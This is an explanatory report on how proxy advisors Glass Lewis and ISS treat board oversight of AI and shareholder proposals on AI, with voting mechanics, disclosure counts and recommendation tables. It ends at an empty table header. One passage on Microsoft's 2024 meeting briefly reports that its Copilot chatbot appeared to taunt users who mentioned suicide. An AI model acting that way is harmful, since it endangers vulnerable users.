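# How Glass Lewis and ISS judge board oversight of AI and shareholder proposals about AI

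## How proxy advisors turn written policies into votes

A proxy advisor is a firm that researches company meetings and recommends to investors how to vote their shares. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate the US market. Both now have to address artificial intelligence (AI) because some shareholders ask companies to report on how they use it, and investors want to know whether boards of directors oversee its risks. Glass Lewis has had a written guideline on board oversight of AI since 2025, while ISS has judged the same matters under its general rules on risk oversight and social proposals. The effect of that difference depends on how a written rule becomes a vote, which takes most of a year and allows for judgment at several points.

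### What shareholders vote on

US public companies hold a shareholder meeting every year, but few shareholders attend. Most vote beforehand by proxy, which means they instruct someone else to cast their votes. The company first sends them a proxy statement, which it also files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as Form DEF 14A. Shareholders are normally asked to elect directors, ratify the choice of auditor and cast an advisory vote on executives' pay, known as "say on pay". Most directors run unopposed, so a vote against one is usually a protest. It is also the main way shareholders can tell a board, or one of its committees, that it has neglected a risk.

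The other route is the shareholder proposal, a resolution an investor puts on the ballot. SEC Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders who meet procedural and substantive tests include a proposal in the company's proxy statement. A company that wants to leave one out must notify the SEC, and it used to ask the SEC's staff to agree in advance that it had legal grounds. For the 2026 season the staff stopped answering nearly all such requests, but *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that companies then excluded proposals at a much higher rate.

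Most shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board may lawfully ignore even one that passes, and few pass. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 789 submissions in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. Of the 425 proposals that had come to a vote when they wrote, 36 passed, nearly all of them on corporate governance, such as shareholder rights or board structure. Environmental and social (E&S) proposals, the class in which ISS places most proposals about AI, did far worse. The percentage of support is therefore the useful measure for an AI proposal, and a recommendation matters mainly through its effect on that percentage.

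### Why funds buy advice, and who sells it

Suppose an index fund owns shares in 3,000 American companies and each ballot has ten items. The fund faces 30,000 decisions a year, most of them within a few weeks in spring. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) puts the share of uncontroversial items at around 95%, but someone still has to identify the rest.

Fund managers cannot simply skip voting. Lux and colleagues trace the demand for advice to legal duties, beginning with the 1974 pension law ERISA, which requires managers of pension plans to vote in the interest of the plan's beneficiaries. In 2003 the SEC required investment advisers to adopt written voting policies that serve their clients' best interests, and it made mutual funds publish their votes. Most managers could not justify the cost of doing the research alone, but an advisor can study a company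 once and sell the result to hundreds of investors. ISS served about 1,600 clients in 2024 and covered some 51,500 meetings in about 100 markets, according to its yearly statement of how it works, *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research and Analysis*.

ISS was founded in 1985. Its majority owner is Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, and the private equity firm General Atlantic holds a minority stake. Glass Lewis entered the market in 2003. Peloton Capital Management, a Canadian private equity firm, and the investor Stephen Smith bought it from two Canadian pension investors in 2021 (Private Equity Wire, *Peloton Capital Management and Stephen Smith acquire Glass Lewis*, 2021). In September 2026 Glass Lewis merged with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analytics. *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*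 (Dina, 2026) reports that the two firms disclosed no financial details and that Glass Lewis serves more than 1,300 investment managers and pension funds.

ISS also owns ISS-Corporate, which sells data, tools and advice to companies, including companies on whose ballots ISS makes recommendations. Some of its pay tools use the same framework that ISS analysts use to judge equity pay plans. This creates a conflict of interest, because a company might buy the service in the hope of a more favorable recommendation. Lux and colleagues note that the SEC acknowledged the problem as early as 2010.

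ISS says a firewall keeps the analysts who write its recommendations apart from ISS-Corporate, a separate legal entity with its own premises and management. Staff on the two sides may not discuss who ISS-Corporate's clients are. Investors who subscribe to ISS can look up which companies pay ISS-Corporate, and how much, but the analysts are not supposed to know. Outsiders have little means of testing ISS's description of these safeguards.

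The separation also matters for reading the two businesses' research on AI. ISS-Corporate sells governance services to companies, and its count of companies that disclose board oversight of AI describes corporate practice. The count is not a voting rule, so falling short of the common practice is not in itself a reason for a vote against a company's directors.

### One recommendation from start to finish

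In a hypothetical case, a shareholder asks a retailer to publish a report on its use of AI, and the retailer puts the proposal on the ballot for a meeting in late May 2026.

The rule that applies to it was developed the year before. ISS runs an annual survey, open to investors, companies and anyone else interested, and holds discussions with clients. It then drafts policy changes and invites public comment. For the 2026 rules, ISS (2025) proposed 19 changes on October 30, 2025, and allowed less than two weeks for comment. According to ISS, only 12 organizations responded, and most of the comments came from institutional investors. ISS released the final policy in late November, and it applied to meetings from February 1, 2026. The calendar repeats each year, and the next changes take effect on February 1, 2027, according to *ISS 2027 Benchmark Policy Updates and the SEC Voting Data Order*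 (Duman, 2026).

Glass Lewis follows a similar timetable. It also runs an annual policy survey, and it published its 2026 guidelines in early December 2025 for meetings after January 1 (Morrison, 2025, *Glass Lewis Posts Proxy Voting Guidelines for 2026 Meetings*).

In spring the retailer files its proxy statement. ISS collects it and codes each agenda item by type to match it to the right rule. An analyst gathers data on the company and writes a report, which at least one other person reviews. The analyst may talk to the retailer or to the shareholder behind the proposal, but the report must disclose any such conversation. ISS uses only public information and tells companies not to share confidential material. This limit matters a great deal for a subject like AI oversight, because a board may question its managers closely about AI every quarter, but the analyst cannot credit that work if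 the company has published nothing about it.

The report ends with a recommendation to vote for or against. In 2024, ISS delivered its standard reports on American companies an average of 21.7 days before the meeting, so the retailer's shareholders would receive the report in early May. The retailer gets a free copy after ISS's clients receive theirs, and ISS may issue a correction if the retailer finds a factual error.

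Investors make the final decision and may vote against the advice. Some use the report as one source among several and have their own staff study the contested items. Others use it to identify the meetings that need attention. As evidence that its advice is not final, ISS notes that it opposed about 12% of say-on-pay resolutions under its standard US policy in 2024, while about 1% failed. This is weaker evidence of investors' independence than it seems, because a resolution can lose a quarter of its support and still pass. The figures therefore don't show how many votes the advice changed.

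### Where benchmark and custom policies part ways

Every client gets much the same service until the analyst has assembled the facts. After that, the policies differ. A benchmark policy is the advisor's own standard set of voting rules. A custom policy is written by or for a single investor, and the advisor applies it on that investor's behalf.

In the retailer's case, the ISS analyst applying the benchmark policy might conclude that the company already discloses enough and recommend a vote against the proposal. If a pension fund's custom policy favors every request for a report on AI, ISS would recommend that the fund vote for the proposal, based on the same facts. An investor whose policy is to back management on all social proposals would receive a recommendation to vote against it, without anyone weighing the retailer's disclosures.

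ISS also sells seven ready-made specialty policies, including one for Catholic investors, one for labor union funds and one that tends to favor boards. The choice of policy can change the advice a great deal. At S&P 500 companies in 2024, ISS opposed 3% of director candidates under its benchmark policy and 33% under its policy for union funds.

ISS administered more than 400 custom policies in 2024, and clients with such policies accounted for about 90% of the shares it processed. The benchmark may matter more than this figure suggests. The figure counts shares, so a few very large managers could account for most of it, and it doesn't measure how far each custom policy departs from the benchmark. An investor who copies the benchmark and changes one rule on executive pay has a custom policy, but would still get the benchmark's recommendations on AI.

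The benchmark is also the only version of ISS's advice that most outsiders see. Under ISS STOXX's *Media Policy* (2026), which covers ISS, journalists can obtain only recommendations made under the benchmark policy. A news story that ISS "opposed" an AI proposal therefore describes the benchmark recommendation, and some ISS clients may have received the opposite advice. Glass Lewis now describes its benchmark as one policy among several, according to *Glass Lewis Releases Benchmark Policy Updates*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. It plans to stop issuing benchmark recommendations in September 2027, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026).

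### How much room a rule leaves

Within any policy, the wording of a rule determines how far a reader can predict the recommendation.

A default rule specifies a vote and its exceptions. For example, ISS's benchmark policy generally recommends voting against directors at companies with dual-class shares, where some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. The exceptions include newly public companies that will end the arrangement within seven years, and companies where the shares with extra votes hold less than 5% of the total voting power. A company outside the exceptions can predict ISS's recommendation months ahead. The rule also makes votes on technology boards harder to interpret, because ISS may oppose a director at a dual-class company year after year for reasons unrelated to AI.

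A case-by-case rule lists factors to weigh and sets no default vote. ISS now applies this approach to environmental and social proposals generally. Its US policy used to lean toward support on four common topics (diversity, political contributions, human rights and climate). In October 2025 ISS proposed dropping that presumption because, it said, proposals on those topics had come to vary widely in scope and relevance. Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) confirms that the final policy dropped it, and suggests that political pressure on proxy advisors and a shift in investor sentiment may have contributed. AI was not one of the four topics, so the presumption had not applied to AI proposals.

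The neutral-sounding phrase "case-by-case" commits a proxy advisor only to reviewing each proposal. An advisor could oppose nineteen out of twenty such proposals and still follow its written policy. Anyone who wants to know how ISS treats AI proposals therefore has to examine the recommendations it has made.

Other rules apply only after a particular event. When a company's say-on-pay vote draws low support, for example, ISS checks the following year whether the board responded to shareholders. Glass Lewis reviews the governing documents of newly listed companies for clauses that force shareholders into arbitration. Glass Lewis's guideline on AI oversight also works largely this way. Such a rule can go years without producing an adverse recommendation, so it is hard to judge from voting records whether it has any effect.

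### Reading the result at a dual-class company

Several large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, have dual-class shares, which can also make the official vote percentage badly understate outside shareholders' support for a proposal. Suppose a company's founders hold 60 million shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds 400 million shares with one vote each. If all shares are voted, and a proposal on AI wins 40% of the outside votes but the founders vote against it, the official result is 16% support.

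| | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Votes (millions) | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 60 | 10 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Outside shareholders | 400 | 1 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| Total | 460 | | 1,000 | 160 | 840 |

The company reports 16% support. The founders own about 13% of the shares but cast 60% of the votes, so the proposal would get only 40% and fail even if every outside shareholder voted for it.

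When the founders all vote against, the official figure equals the support among outside shareholders multiplied by their share of the votes cast. An analyst can therefore estimate that support by dividing the official figure, 16%, by 0.4, which gives 40%. This calculation assumes that every outside share is voted. If a fifth of them went unvoted, the same 40% support among the rest would produce 128 million votes out of 920 million, or 13.9%. Dividing that by 0.4 gives just under 35%, about five points too low. The method also fails if the founders split their votes, or if the analyst miscounts the ordinary shares the founders hold alongside their special ones.

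## Rules and data on board oversight of AI

Neither Glass Lewis nor ISS normally opposes a director because a company has failed to explain who oversees AI. Glass Lewis says companies should explain this, but it opposes directors over AI oversight only after something has gone wrong. ISS has no AI rule for directors and would have to rely on a general provision about serious failures of oversight. The firms therefore differ more in what they ask of companies beforehand than in how they could respond to a failure.

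### Glass Lewis's guideline

Glass Lewis' *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* keep the AI guideline from 2025 and list no changes on AI. The guideline covers every company that develops AI or uses it in its operations. This is a wide group, since 78% of organizations worldwide reported using AI in 2024, according to a Stanford index cited in ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026).

Glass Lewis asks these companies for "clear disclosure" of the board's role in overseeing AI, including how they keep directors "fully versed" in a fast-moving subject. In softer language, it suggests that they adopt internal frameworks that address ethics, and that boards fill gaps in their knowledge through training or by appointing directors with AI expertise. It lets each company decide whether to assign oversight to the full board, a separate committee, an existing committee, or particular directors.

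Unless there has been a material incident, Glass Lewis will "generally not make voting recommendations" based on AI oversight or disclosure, so a company that ignores the guideline usually faces no penalty under it.

Glass Lewis does penalize nondisclosure on some other subjects. If a company in the Russell 1000, an index of roughly the thousand largest US companies, doesn't explicitly disclose the board's role in overseeing environmental and social issues, Glass Lewis generally recommends voting against the chair of its governance committee. It will also consider opposing the board chair of a company that takes on a lot of financial risk and doesn't disclose any board-level oversight of it. Glass Lewis instead based its AI rule on its cybersecurity rule, and some of the wording is identical.

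Glass Lewis gives no explicit reason for this choice. One plausible reason is that nearly half of the S&P 100, an index of 100 very large US companies, disclosed no board oversight of AI in 2025. A rule penalizing nondisclosure would have led Glass Lewis to oppose directors at dozens of these companies at once.

The cybersecurity rule is an awkward model for AI. Since 2023 the SEC has required companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity risk, so investors get that information whatever Glass Lewis does. For AI, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has only recommended that companies disclose their oversight arrangements. A company can say nothing about AI without breaking a specific SEC rule or losing Glass Lewis's support for its directors.

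After an incident, Glass Lewis looks for evidence that poor oversight or management of AI caused material harm to shareholders. If it finds any, it reviews the company's governance, identifies the directors or committees responsible for AI risk, and assesses how the board responded and what the company disclosed. If the oversight, response or disclosure was insufficient, Glass Lewis "may recommend against appropriate directors", but it is not required to. The guideline was still current in August 2026, when the law firm Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Directors Summary Chart 2026* (2026) listed it among the policies that can count against directors.

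The guideline doesn't specify who should be held accountable for a failure if the company never made anyone responsible for AI, so Glass Lewis's analysts have to use their own judgment. On other subjects, Glass Lewis names a fallback. It may hold members of the audit committee accountable for environmental and social failures, and the chair of the governance committee for missing climate disclosures.

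### ISS's general provision

ISS generally recommends voting for directors unless one of its listed exceptions applies. The exception that best fits an AI failure appears under "Governance Failures" in ISS's *Concise Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026). "Under extraordinary circumstances", ISS will oppose individual directors, committee members or the entire board for "[m]aterial failures of governance, stewardship, risk oversight, or fiduciary responsibilities".

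A footnote gives examples of failed risk oversight:

- bribery
- large or serial fines or sanctions from regulators
- clearly inadequate supervision of environmental and social risks, such as climate change
- major court defeats or legal settlements
- hedging of company stock

ISS's list does not mention AI, but ISS says the list is incomplete. The concise guidelines, a selection from the full rulebook, also contain no separate rule on AI oversight. The 2026 changes that Cooley summarizes concern pay, governance and environmental and social proposals.

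ISS's threshold is high and vague. The failure must be material and the circumstances extraordinary, but the concise guidelines define neither word. Unlike Glass Lewis, ISS does not require proof that shareholders suffered harm. Its wording is also firmer once a case passes the threshold, because it calls for a vote against the directors, while Glass Lewis only "may" oppose them.

ISS could add AI to its director rules in two ways, both of which it has used for other subjects. It could add an example to the footnote, as it did for environmental and social issues, according to the law firm Olshan's comparison of the old and new wording. Or it could write a separate rule, as it has for climate. At companies with very high greenhouse gas emissions, ISS generally opposes the chair of the responsible committee if the company has not published detailed climate disclosures and set suitable targets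 for cutting emissions, even if no disaster has occurred.

The 2027 policy update that Duman reports will be in force by next spring's meetings, so it is worth checking the provision against the new text when preparing for them.

### One company under both rules

Norvale is an invented health insurer in the Russell 1000 that uses an AI system to approve or reject claims. Its proxy statement describes how the board oversees environmental and social issues but does not mention AI. This falls short of what Glass Lewis asks for, and an investor with a strict custom policy might vote against a director for that reason. But under their benchmark policies, neither Glass Lewis nor ISS would oppose any director over AI.

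The following winter, a fault in the system leads Norvale to reject 60,000 valid claims. A regulator fines it $400 million, it pays more to settle a lawsuit, and its share price falls by a quarter.

Material harm to shareholders is now easy to show, so the argument under Glass Lewis's guideline would be about its cause. If Norvale had tested the system well and the board had received regular reports on it, a defender could argue that the software failed despite sound oversight. That defense would fail if internal auditors had warned the board a year earlier. Glass Lewis would then have to decide whom to hold responsible, perhaps the audit committee or the whole board, because Norvale never assigned AI to a committee. Directors who had quickly repaid customers and published a proper oversight plan would have a better chance of keeping Glass Lewis's support.

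ISS's analysis could be shorter. The fine and the settlement both match examples in its footnote, so an analyst could recommend against directors without assessing the AI system. The analyst would still have to decide whether the circumstances were extraordinary.

The two firms' rules differ more clearly if the facts change. Suppose regulators never notice, and the wrongful rejections raise Norvale's profits. Shareholders have lost nothing so far, so Glass Lewis's AI guideline doesn't apply. ISS could still treat the case as poor oversight of a social issue. Glass Lewis might also hold the directors responsible under its general rule on environmental and social risks, which covers mismanagement that has threatened shareholder value without yet reducing it. Suppose instead that an AI pricing model loses Norvale $1 billion without breaking any law. Glass Lewis's AI guideline fits this case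 well. None of ISS's examples fits it, but ISS's general wording is broad enough to cover it.

Neither the policies of Glass Lewis and ISS nor their published studies of AI disclosure name a director whom either firm opposed over AI. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because the firms give the reasons for their recommendations in reports they sell to clients, and an AI failure could easily be part of a broader complaint about fines or lawsuits.

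### What investors told the two firms

Glass Lewis's guideline follows the answers to its 2024 policy survey fairly closely. In that survey, 65% of US investors said that all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI governance and ethics. Fewer agreed on how to structure that oversight. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, a Glass Lewis study, reports that 46% wanted the full board or a committee to oversee AI, and 49% wanted companies to write this responsibility into a committee charter or similar document. Glass Lewis therefore asks every company that uses AI to disclose how its board oversees it, but lets each company choose the structure.

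In the 2025 survey, 67% of US investors said they judged AI issues case by case, and 29% had no benchmark or voting policy on them. These results give some support to Glass Lewis's decision not to impose a default vote.

In ISS's 2025 survey, 58% of investors thought it was already time for companies that use AI significantly to apply a global framework for evaluating its risks. Among respondents who were not investors, a group that includes companies, 84% thought it was probably premature for most companies to disclose such frameworks. *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability* (Suljanovic, 2026) reports that nearly all the investors also supported public disclosure of board oversight. Despite this support, ISS chose not to write a rule. Opposition from the other respondents may have contributed, but ISS has not given that as its reason.

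The 65% and the 58% can't be used to compare the views of the two firms' clients, because the surveys differed in scope. Glass Lewis's figure covers US investors and all companies. ISS put its questions under an "all countries" heading, as Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season* shows, and asked about heavy users of AI. Neither Wenger nor Suljanovic gives the number of respondents, so the 58% could represent hundreds of investors or a few dozen. Investors who want disclosure may also be unwilling to vote against a director to get it.

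### Counting the companies that disclose oversight

Published estimates of the share of large US companies that disclose board oversight of AI range from 1.6% to 54%, mostly because the estimates use different definitions and cover different years and company sizes.

ISS-Corporate's *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024) is the earliest of these counts. It covers proxy statements that S&P 500 companies filed between September 2022 and September 2023. A company qualified if it disclosed any one of three things: board or committee responsibility for AI, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board. Most of the companies that qualified had a director with AI expertise (13% of all companies), and only 1.6% of all companies disclosed explicit board or committee responsibility.

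The combined figure for 2024 was 31.6%, according to ISS-Corporate's *Roughly One-Third of Large U.S. Companies Now Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2025). Director expertise had risen to 20% and explicit responsibility to 11%, with the latter accounting for more than half of the growth. Companies that assigned responsibility had mostly chosen audit and risk committees in earlier years, but in 2024 they most often chose the full board.

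ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* reports board oversight of AI at 22% of S&P 500 companies in 2025, an apparent fall of almost ten percentage points from the 2024 figure.

The fall almost certainly comes from a changed definition. ISS-Corporate now reports directors' skills separately. Suljanovic reports that 69% of S&P 500 companies had no director with clearly disclosed AI skills, so about 31% had at least one and would have qualified under the old definition. The old measure for 2025 would therefore have been between 31%, if every company with explicit oversight also had a skilled director, and 53%, if none did. In the two earlier studies, the components add up almost exactly to the total, which suggests that few companies had both and that the 2025 figure would have been toward the top of that range.

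This calculation assumes that ISS-Corporate identified AI expertise in much the same way each year. If it did, the right comparison for the 22% is the 11% from 2024, and explicit oversight roughly doubled. In separate ISS figures reported in Mondaq's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season*, the share of S&P 500 companies that explicitly identified AI as a matter for board oversight also rose, from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025.

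Glass Lewis's much higher figure is for much larger companies. Wenger reviewed the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100 and found that 54% disclosed oversight by the full board or a committee. Those companies are also in the S&P 500. If 22% of the S&P 500, or about 110 companies, disclosed oversight, and 54 of them are in the S&P 100, then about 56 of the other 400 did, or 14%. Both results can be right if smaller companies disclose oversight much less often.

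Board-level oversight of AI seems to be less common outside the S&P 500. In data from January 2026, ISS found it at 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%. About 110 of those 245 are in the S&P 500, and the share among companies outside the index is about 5%.

| Study | Companies | Period | What counted as oversight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | Sept. 2022 to Sept. 2023 | Board or committee responsibility, director expertise, or ethics board | about 15% |
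| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | Sept. 2022 to Sept. 2023 | Explicit board or committee responsibility only | 1.6% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2024 | Board or committee responsibility, director expertise, or ethics board | 31.6% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2024 | Explicit board or committee responsibility only | 11% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2025 | Board oversight, with director skills reported separately | 22% |
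| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | Oversight by the full board or a committee | 54% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies | January 2026 | Board-level oversight | 8% |

Sector rankings also depend on how they are calculated. ISS lists financials and health care among the five leading sectors for AI oversight, while Suljanovic places them near the bottom, with only about 5% of their companies disclosing any. ISS ranked sectors by their share of the 245 companies that disclosed oversight, so a sector with many listed companies can rank high even if few of them disclose. An investor who wants to know whether a typical bank discloses AI oversight needs the rate within the sector.

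### Why disclosure is weak evidence of oversight

These counts include companies that publish a statement about who is responsible for overseeing AI. The committee described in the statement may question managers closely every quarter or hear a short presentation once a year.

Wenger compared three companies that disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025. Meta assigned oversight to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, but disclosed neither directors' skills nor any continuing education for them. Citigroup's Technology Committee reviewed the bank's policies on generative AI, and its directors received training that covered AI, although Citigroup identified none of them as an AI expert. Lockheed Martin's full board kept primary oversight and assigned specific tasks to three committees. The company also identified directors with AI expertise and described its AI ethics policy. All three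 companies count equally toward the 54% that disclosed oversight, but Wenger thought some investors might find Meta's disclosure insufficient for a company that uses AI so heavily.

Lockheed Martin received no AI proposals from shareholders in 2025, and Wenger suggests that its disclosures and contact with investors may have prevented them. But ISS observes that AI proposals go mostly to large technology and e-commerce companies, so a defense contractor might have received none anyway.

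A published AI policy is somewhat better evidence, because it can commit managers to specific procedures. ISS-Corporate, which sells governance services to companies that want to improve, makes this argument. Companies often disclose a policy or board oversight without the other. Wenger found that 45% of the S&P 100 had disclosed an AI policy or a clear description of one, but only 28% had disclosed both a policy and board oversight. By subtraction, about a quarter disclosed oversight with no policy, and 29% disclosed neither. Having a director with AI skills doesn't guarantee that a company has a policy, since ISS found that 16% of companies had such a director while 9% had a policy.

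A company's silence about board oversight of AI is just as hard to interpret, because no specific rule requires a board that supervises AI closely to say so. None of these counts measures whether companies that disclose oversight go on to have fewer or less costly AI failures, which is what an investor would most like to know.

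## How the two firms advised on AI proposals

ISS and Glass Lewis gave the same advice on nine of the ten votes on AI proposals between 2023 and 2025 for which both firms' recommendations are publicly known. They disagreed on the other, a proposal at Microsoft in December 2025. They supported most requests for more disclosure. Their written tests overlap heavily, which helps explain the agreement, but the tests are loose enough that either firm could have defended the opposite advice in many of these cases.

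### The written tests

Glass Lewis did not change its short passage on AI proposals for 2026. The firm encourages companies to disclose enough for shareholders to "broadly understand" how they use AI and whether they have considered the ethics of doing so. It judges each proposal case by case, looking at what the proposal requests, what the company and its peers disclose about their use and oversight of AI, and any lawsuits, fines or prominent controversies over the company's AI. It also looks for other signs that the company's handling of AI poses a clear risk to shareholder value.

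Glass Lewis also judges AI proposals by its general approach to shareholder proposals, which can favor either the proponent or the company. It tends to support requests for better disclosure of relevant risks if the company's current disclosure is inadequate. But it prefers to leave daily management to the board, and it puts a lot of weight on whether the issue is financially material to the company.

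ISS uses its general rule for E&S proposals. Its main concern is whether the proposal is likely to protect or enhance shareholder value, and its analysts consider:

- whether legislation or regulation would deal with the issue better
- whether the company has already responded sufficiently
- whether the request is too burdensome or too prescriptive
- how the company's approach compares with industry practice
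- whether the company has faced significant controversies, fines or lawsuits over the issue
- for disclosure requests, whether enough information is already public, and whether a report would reveal confidential information

An analyst at either firm would spend most of the time on a company's existing disclosure and past controversies. ISS lists more grounds for opposing a proposal, while Glass Lewis starts from the view that companies should explain how they use AI. The wording of the policies alone suggests that Glass Lewis would be slightly more likely to support AI proposals.

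In February 2026 ISS dropped its presumption of support for common requests on climate, diversity, human rights and political spending. Its test for AI proposals did not change, but the new policy could affect an AI proposal that also concerns one of those topics, such as a request that Amazon explain how its new data centers fit its climate targets.

There is no obvious sign that the change hurt such proposals. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, Mishra's summary of ISS research, reports that average support for climate proposals rose from 12.1% in 2025 to 18.2% in 2026. This is weak evidence about the effect of ISS's advice because the number and mix of proposals also changed.

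Neither test is certain to survive 2027, when ISS next updates its policy and Glass Lewis retires its benchmark.

### Recommendations and results, 2023 to 2025

ISS and Glass Lewis sell their reports to clients, so most of their recommendations and reasons stay private. The fullest public list is in *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, by Cave, O'Brien and Hearon (2024), consultants at FTI Consulting. It covers 20 AI proposals that went to a vote between January 2023 and June 2024, with Glass Lewis's recommendation on all 20 but ISS's on only seven.

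ISS's recommendations on two of the proposals come from Open MIC, a nonprofit that co-filed both. Glass Lewis's positions for Microsoft's 2024 meeting come from its own client report, *Proxy Paper Microsoft Corporation* (2024). The table covers the main votes, and a dash means that these sources do not give the recommendation, reason or result.

| Meeting | Request | Glass Lewis | ISS | Stated reason | Support |
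|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2023 | Two reports on human rights risks | For both | For both | — | 34.2%, 37.5% |
| Meta, May 2023 | Report on human rights risks | For | For | — | 17.0% |
| Alphabet, June 2023 | Reports on human rights risks and on algorithms | For both | For both | — | 18.0%, 17.0% |
| Microsoft, Dec. 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | Against | Against | Both: company already discloses enough | 21.2% |
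| Apple, Feb. 2024 | Report on AI use and ethics | For | For | — | 37.5% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Two reports on human rights risks | For both | — | — | 16.8%, 19.1% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI and human rights | Against | — | — | 9.7% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | For | ISS: more disclosure would help shareholders | 16.7% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | Report on AI use and ethics | For | — | — | 43.3% |
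| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | For | — | 17.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Make audit committee responsible for AI | For | — | — | 7.4% |
| Microsoft, Dec. 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | — | Glass Lewis: could inform shareholders' decisions | — |
| Microsoft, Dec. 2024 | Report on sources of AI training data | For | — | Glass Lewis: would clarify how company manages AI risk | 36.2% |
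| Microsoft, Dec. 2024 | Report on AI for oil and gas producers | Against | — | Glass Lewis: no financially material risk shown | 9.6% |
| Microsoft, Dec. 2025 | Assess safeguards against customers' misuse of AI and cloud products | Against | For | — | over 26% |

Glass Lewis supported 17 of the 20 proposals that Cave and colleagues list, and 19 of 24 when the four later Microsoft proposals are included. ISS supported nine of the ten for which its position is public, but that sample probably overstates its support, because proponents have reason to publicize only favorable recommendations. For example, the National Legal and Policy Center's *Influential Proxy Advisor Backs NLPC's Proposal on Microsoft's AI Risks* (2024) publicized Glass Lewis's support for the center's request about training data without giving ISS's position.

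That request is also an exception to the usual politics of E&S proposals. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, is known for "anti-ESG" proposals, which averaged about 1.6% support in 2026. Its AI proposal at Microsoft won 36.19%, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, close to what the AFL-CIO labor federation won at Apple. A plain request for disclosure about AI could attract investors regardless of who filed it.

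Support fell in 2025, when the group presented a similar request at Microsoft and won just over 13%, according to GeekWire. A change in either firm's advice might explain part of the drop, but GeekWire gives the firms' recommendations on only one of that year's proposals.

### The split at Microsoft

That proposal asked Microsoft to assess how well it prevents customers from using its AI and cloud products to violate human rights or international humanitarian law. It followed reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology in its attacks on Palestinians. Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit's access to some services in September 2025, after finding evidence that supported a *Guardian* report on surveillance. Fifty-eight other shareholders joined the filing, and an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League campaigned against it.

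GeekWire reports that ISS supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it, but does not give either firm's reasons. It calls ISS's support rare for a first-time filing.

Both firms' written tests could justify a recommendation for or against the proposal. Under both tests, the controversy was a reason to support it. Microsoft's response in September could be taken as evidence that its safeguards worked, which would favor opposing the proposal, or that they worked only after journalists intervened, which would favor supporting it.

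Differences between the two firms' rules might still have contributed. At the time of the meeting, before February 2026, ISS still leaned toward supporting some human rights proposals. Glass Lewis puts more explicit weight on financial materiality, and its treatment of the 2024 oil and gas proposal suggests how this could lead it to oppose proposals that criticize a controversial business line. Glass Lewis described a whistleblower complaint and staff resignations over Microsoft's work for oil companies, but opposed the proposal because the proponent had shown no tangible financial harm and Microsoft already disclosed a good deal.

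But at the same 2024 meeting, Glass Lewis supported a proposal for a report on the risks of developing military weapons, reasoning that shareholders could learn more about the financial and reputational risks of Microsoft's military work. Glass Lewis had therefore accepted a year earlier that military customers could pose a risk worth reporting on. The 2025 split most likely came from different judgments about Microsoft's existing safeguards or the wording of the request, rather than from a difference between the rules.

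### The same request at three companies

The investment firm Arjuna Capital submitted much the same proposal to Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, asking each for a yearly report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation and what it was doing about them. Even when Glass Lewis and ISS agreed, their advice on these proposals depended heavily on the company.

In December 2023 both firms opposed the request at Microsoft because they thought its disclosures were sufficient. About five months later, both supported it at Meta. Meta's board had made a similar defense, citing its responsible AI principles, board oversight and work on watermarks, but ISS was not persuaded. According to Open MIC's *Shareholders Prepare to Vote on Handling of Generative AI* (2024), ISS cited a European Union investigation into whether Meta had done enough to protect elections, and noted that the European Commission was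 asking Meta for similar information. Open MIC wanted the proposal to pass and chose which parts of ISS's report to quote, but the quoted reasons fit ISS's written factors well.

Outside shareholders supported the proposals much more than the official results suggest, because both Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares. Open MIC estimates their support at 53.6% at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet. Dividing the official results by outside shareholders' share of voting power gives only about 43% and 38%, but this assumes that all outside shareholders voted. Open MIC's figures would be right for both companies if about 71% of the outside votes were cast, which is plausible.

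Arjuna brought the request to Microsoft again in December 2024, and Glass Lewis, which had opposed it before, supported it. Microsoft had by then published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, so it was disclosing more than when Glass Lewis had found its disclosure adequate. Glass Lewis now wanted shareholders to learn how effective Microsoft's policies were. It also had new controversies to consider. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot had appeared to taunt users who mentioned suicide, and an engineer had warned the board about violent and sexual images from the company's image generator.

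Glass Lewis's test covers both disclosure and controversies, but the firm does not say how it weighs them. Microsoft could have improved its disclosure and still lost Glass Lewis's support.

### Results in 2026

Most AI proposals in 2026 did poorly. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) gives results for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but not the firm's recommendations. The last column below estimates support among outside shareholders at the two dual-class companies, assuming they all voted.

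| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 | Estimated outside support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
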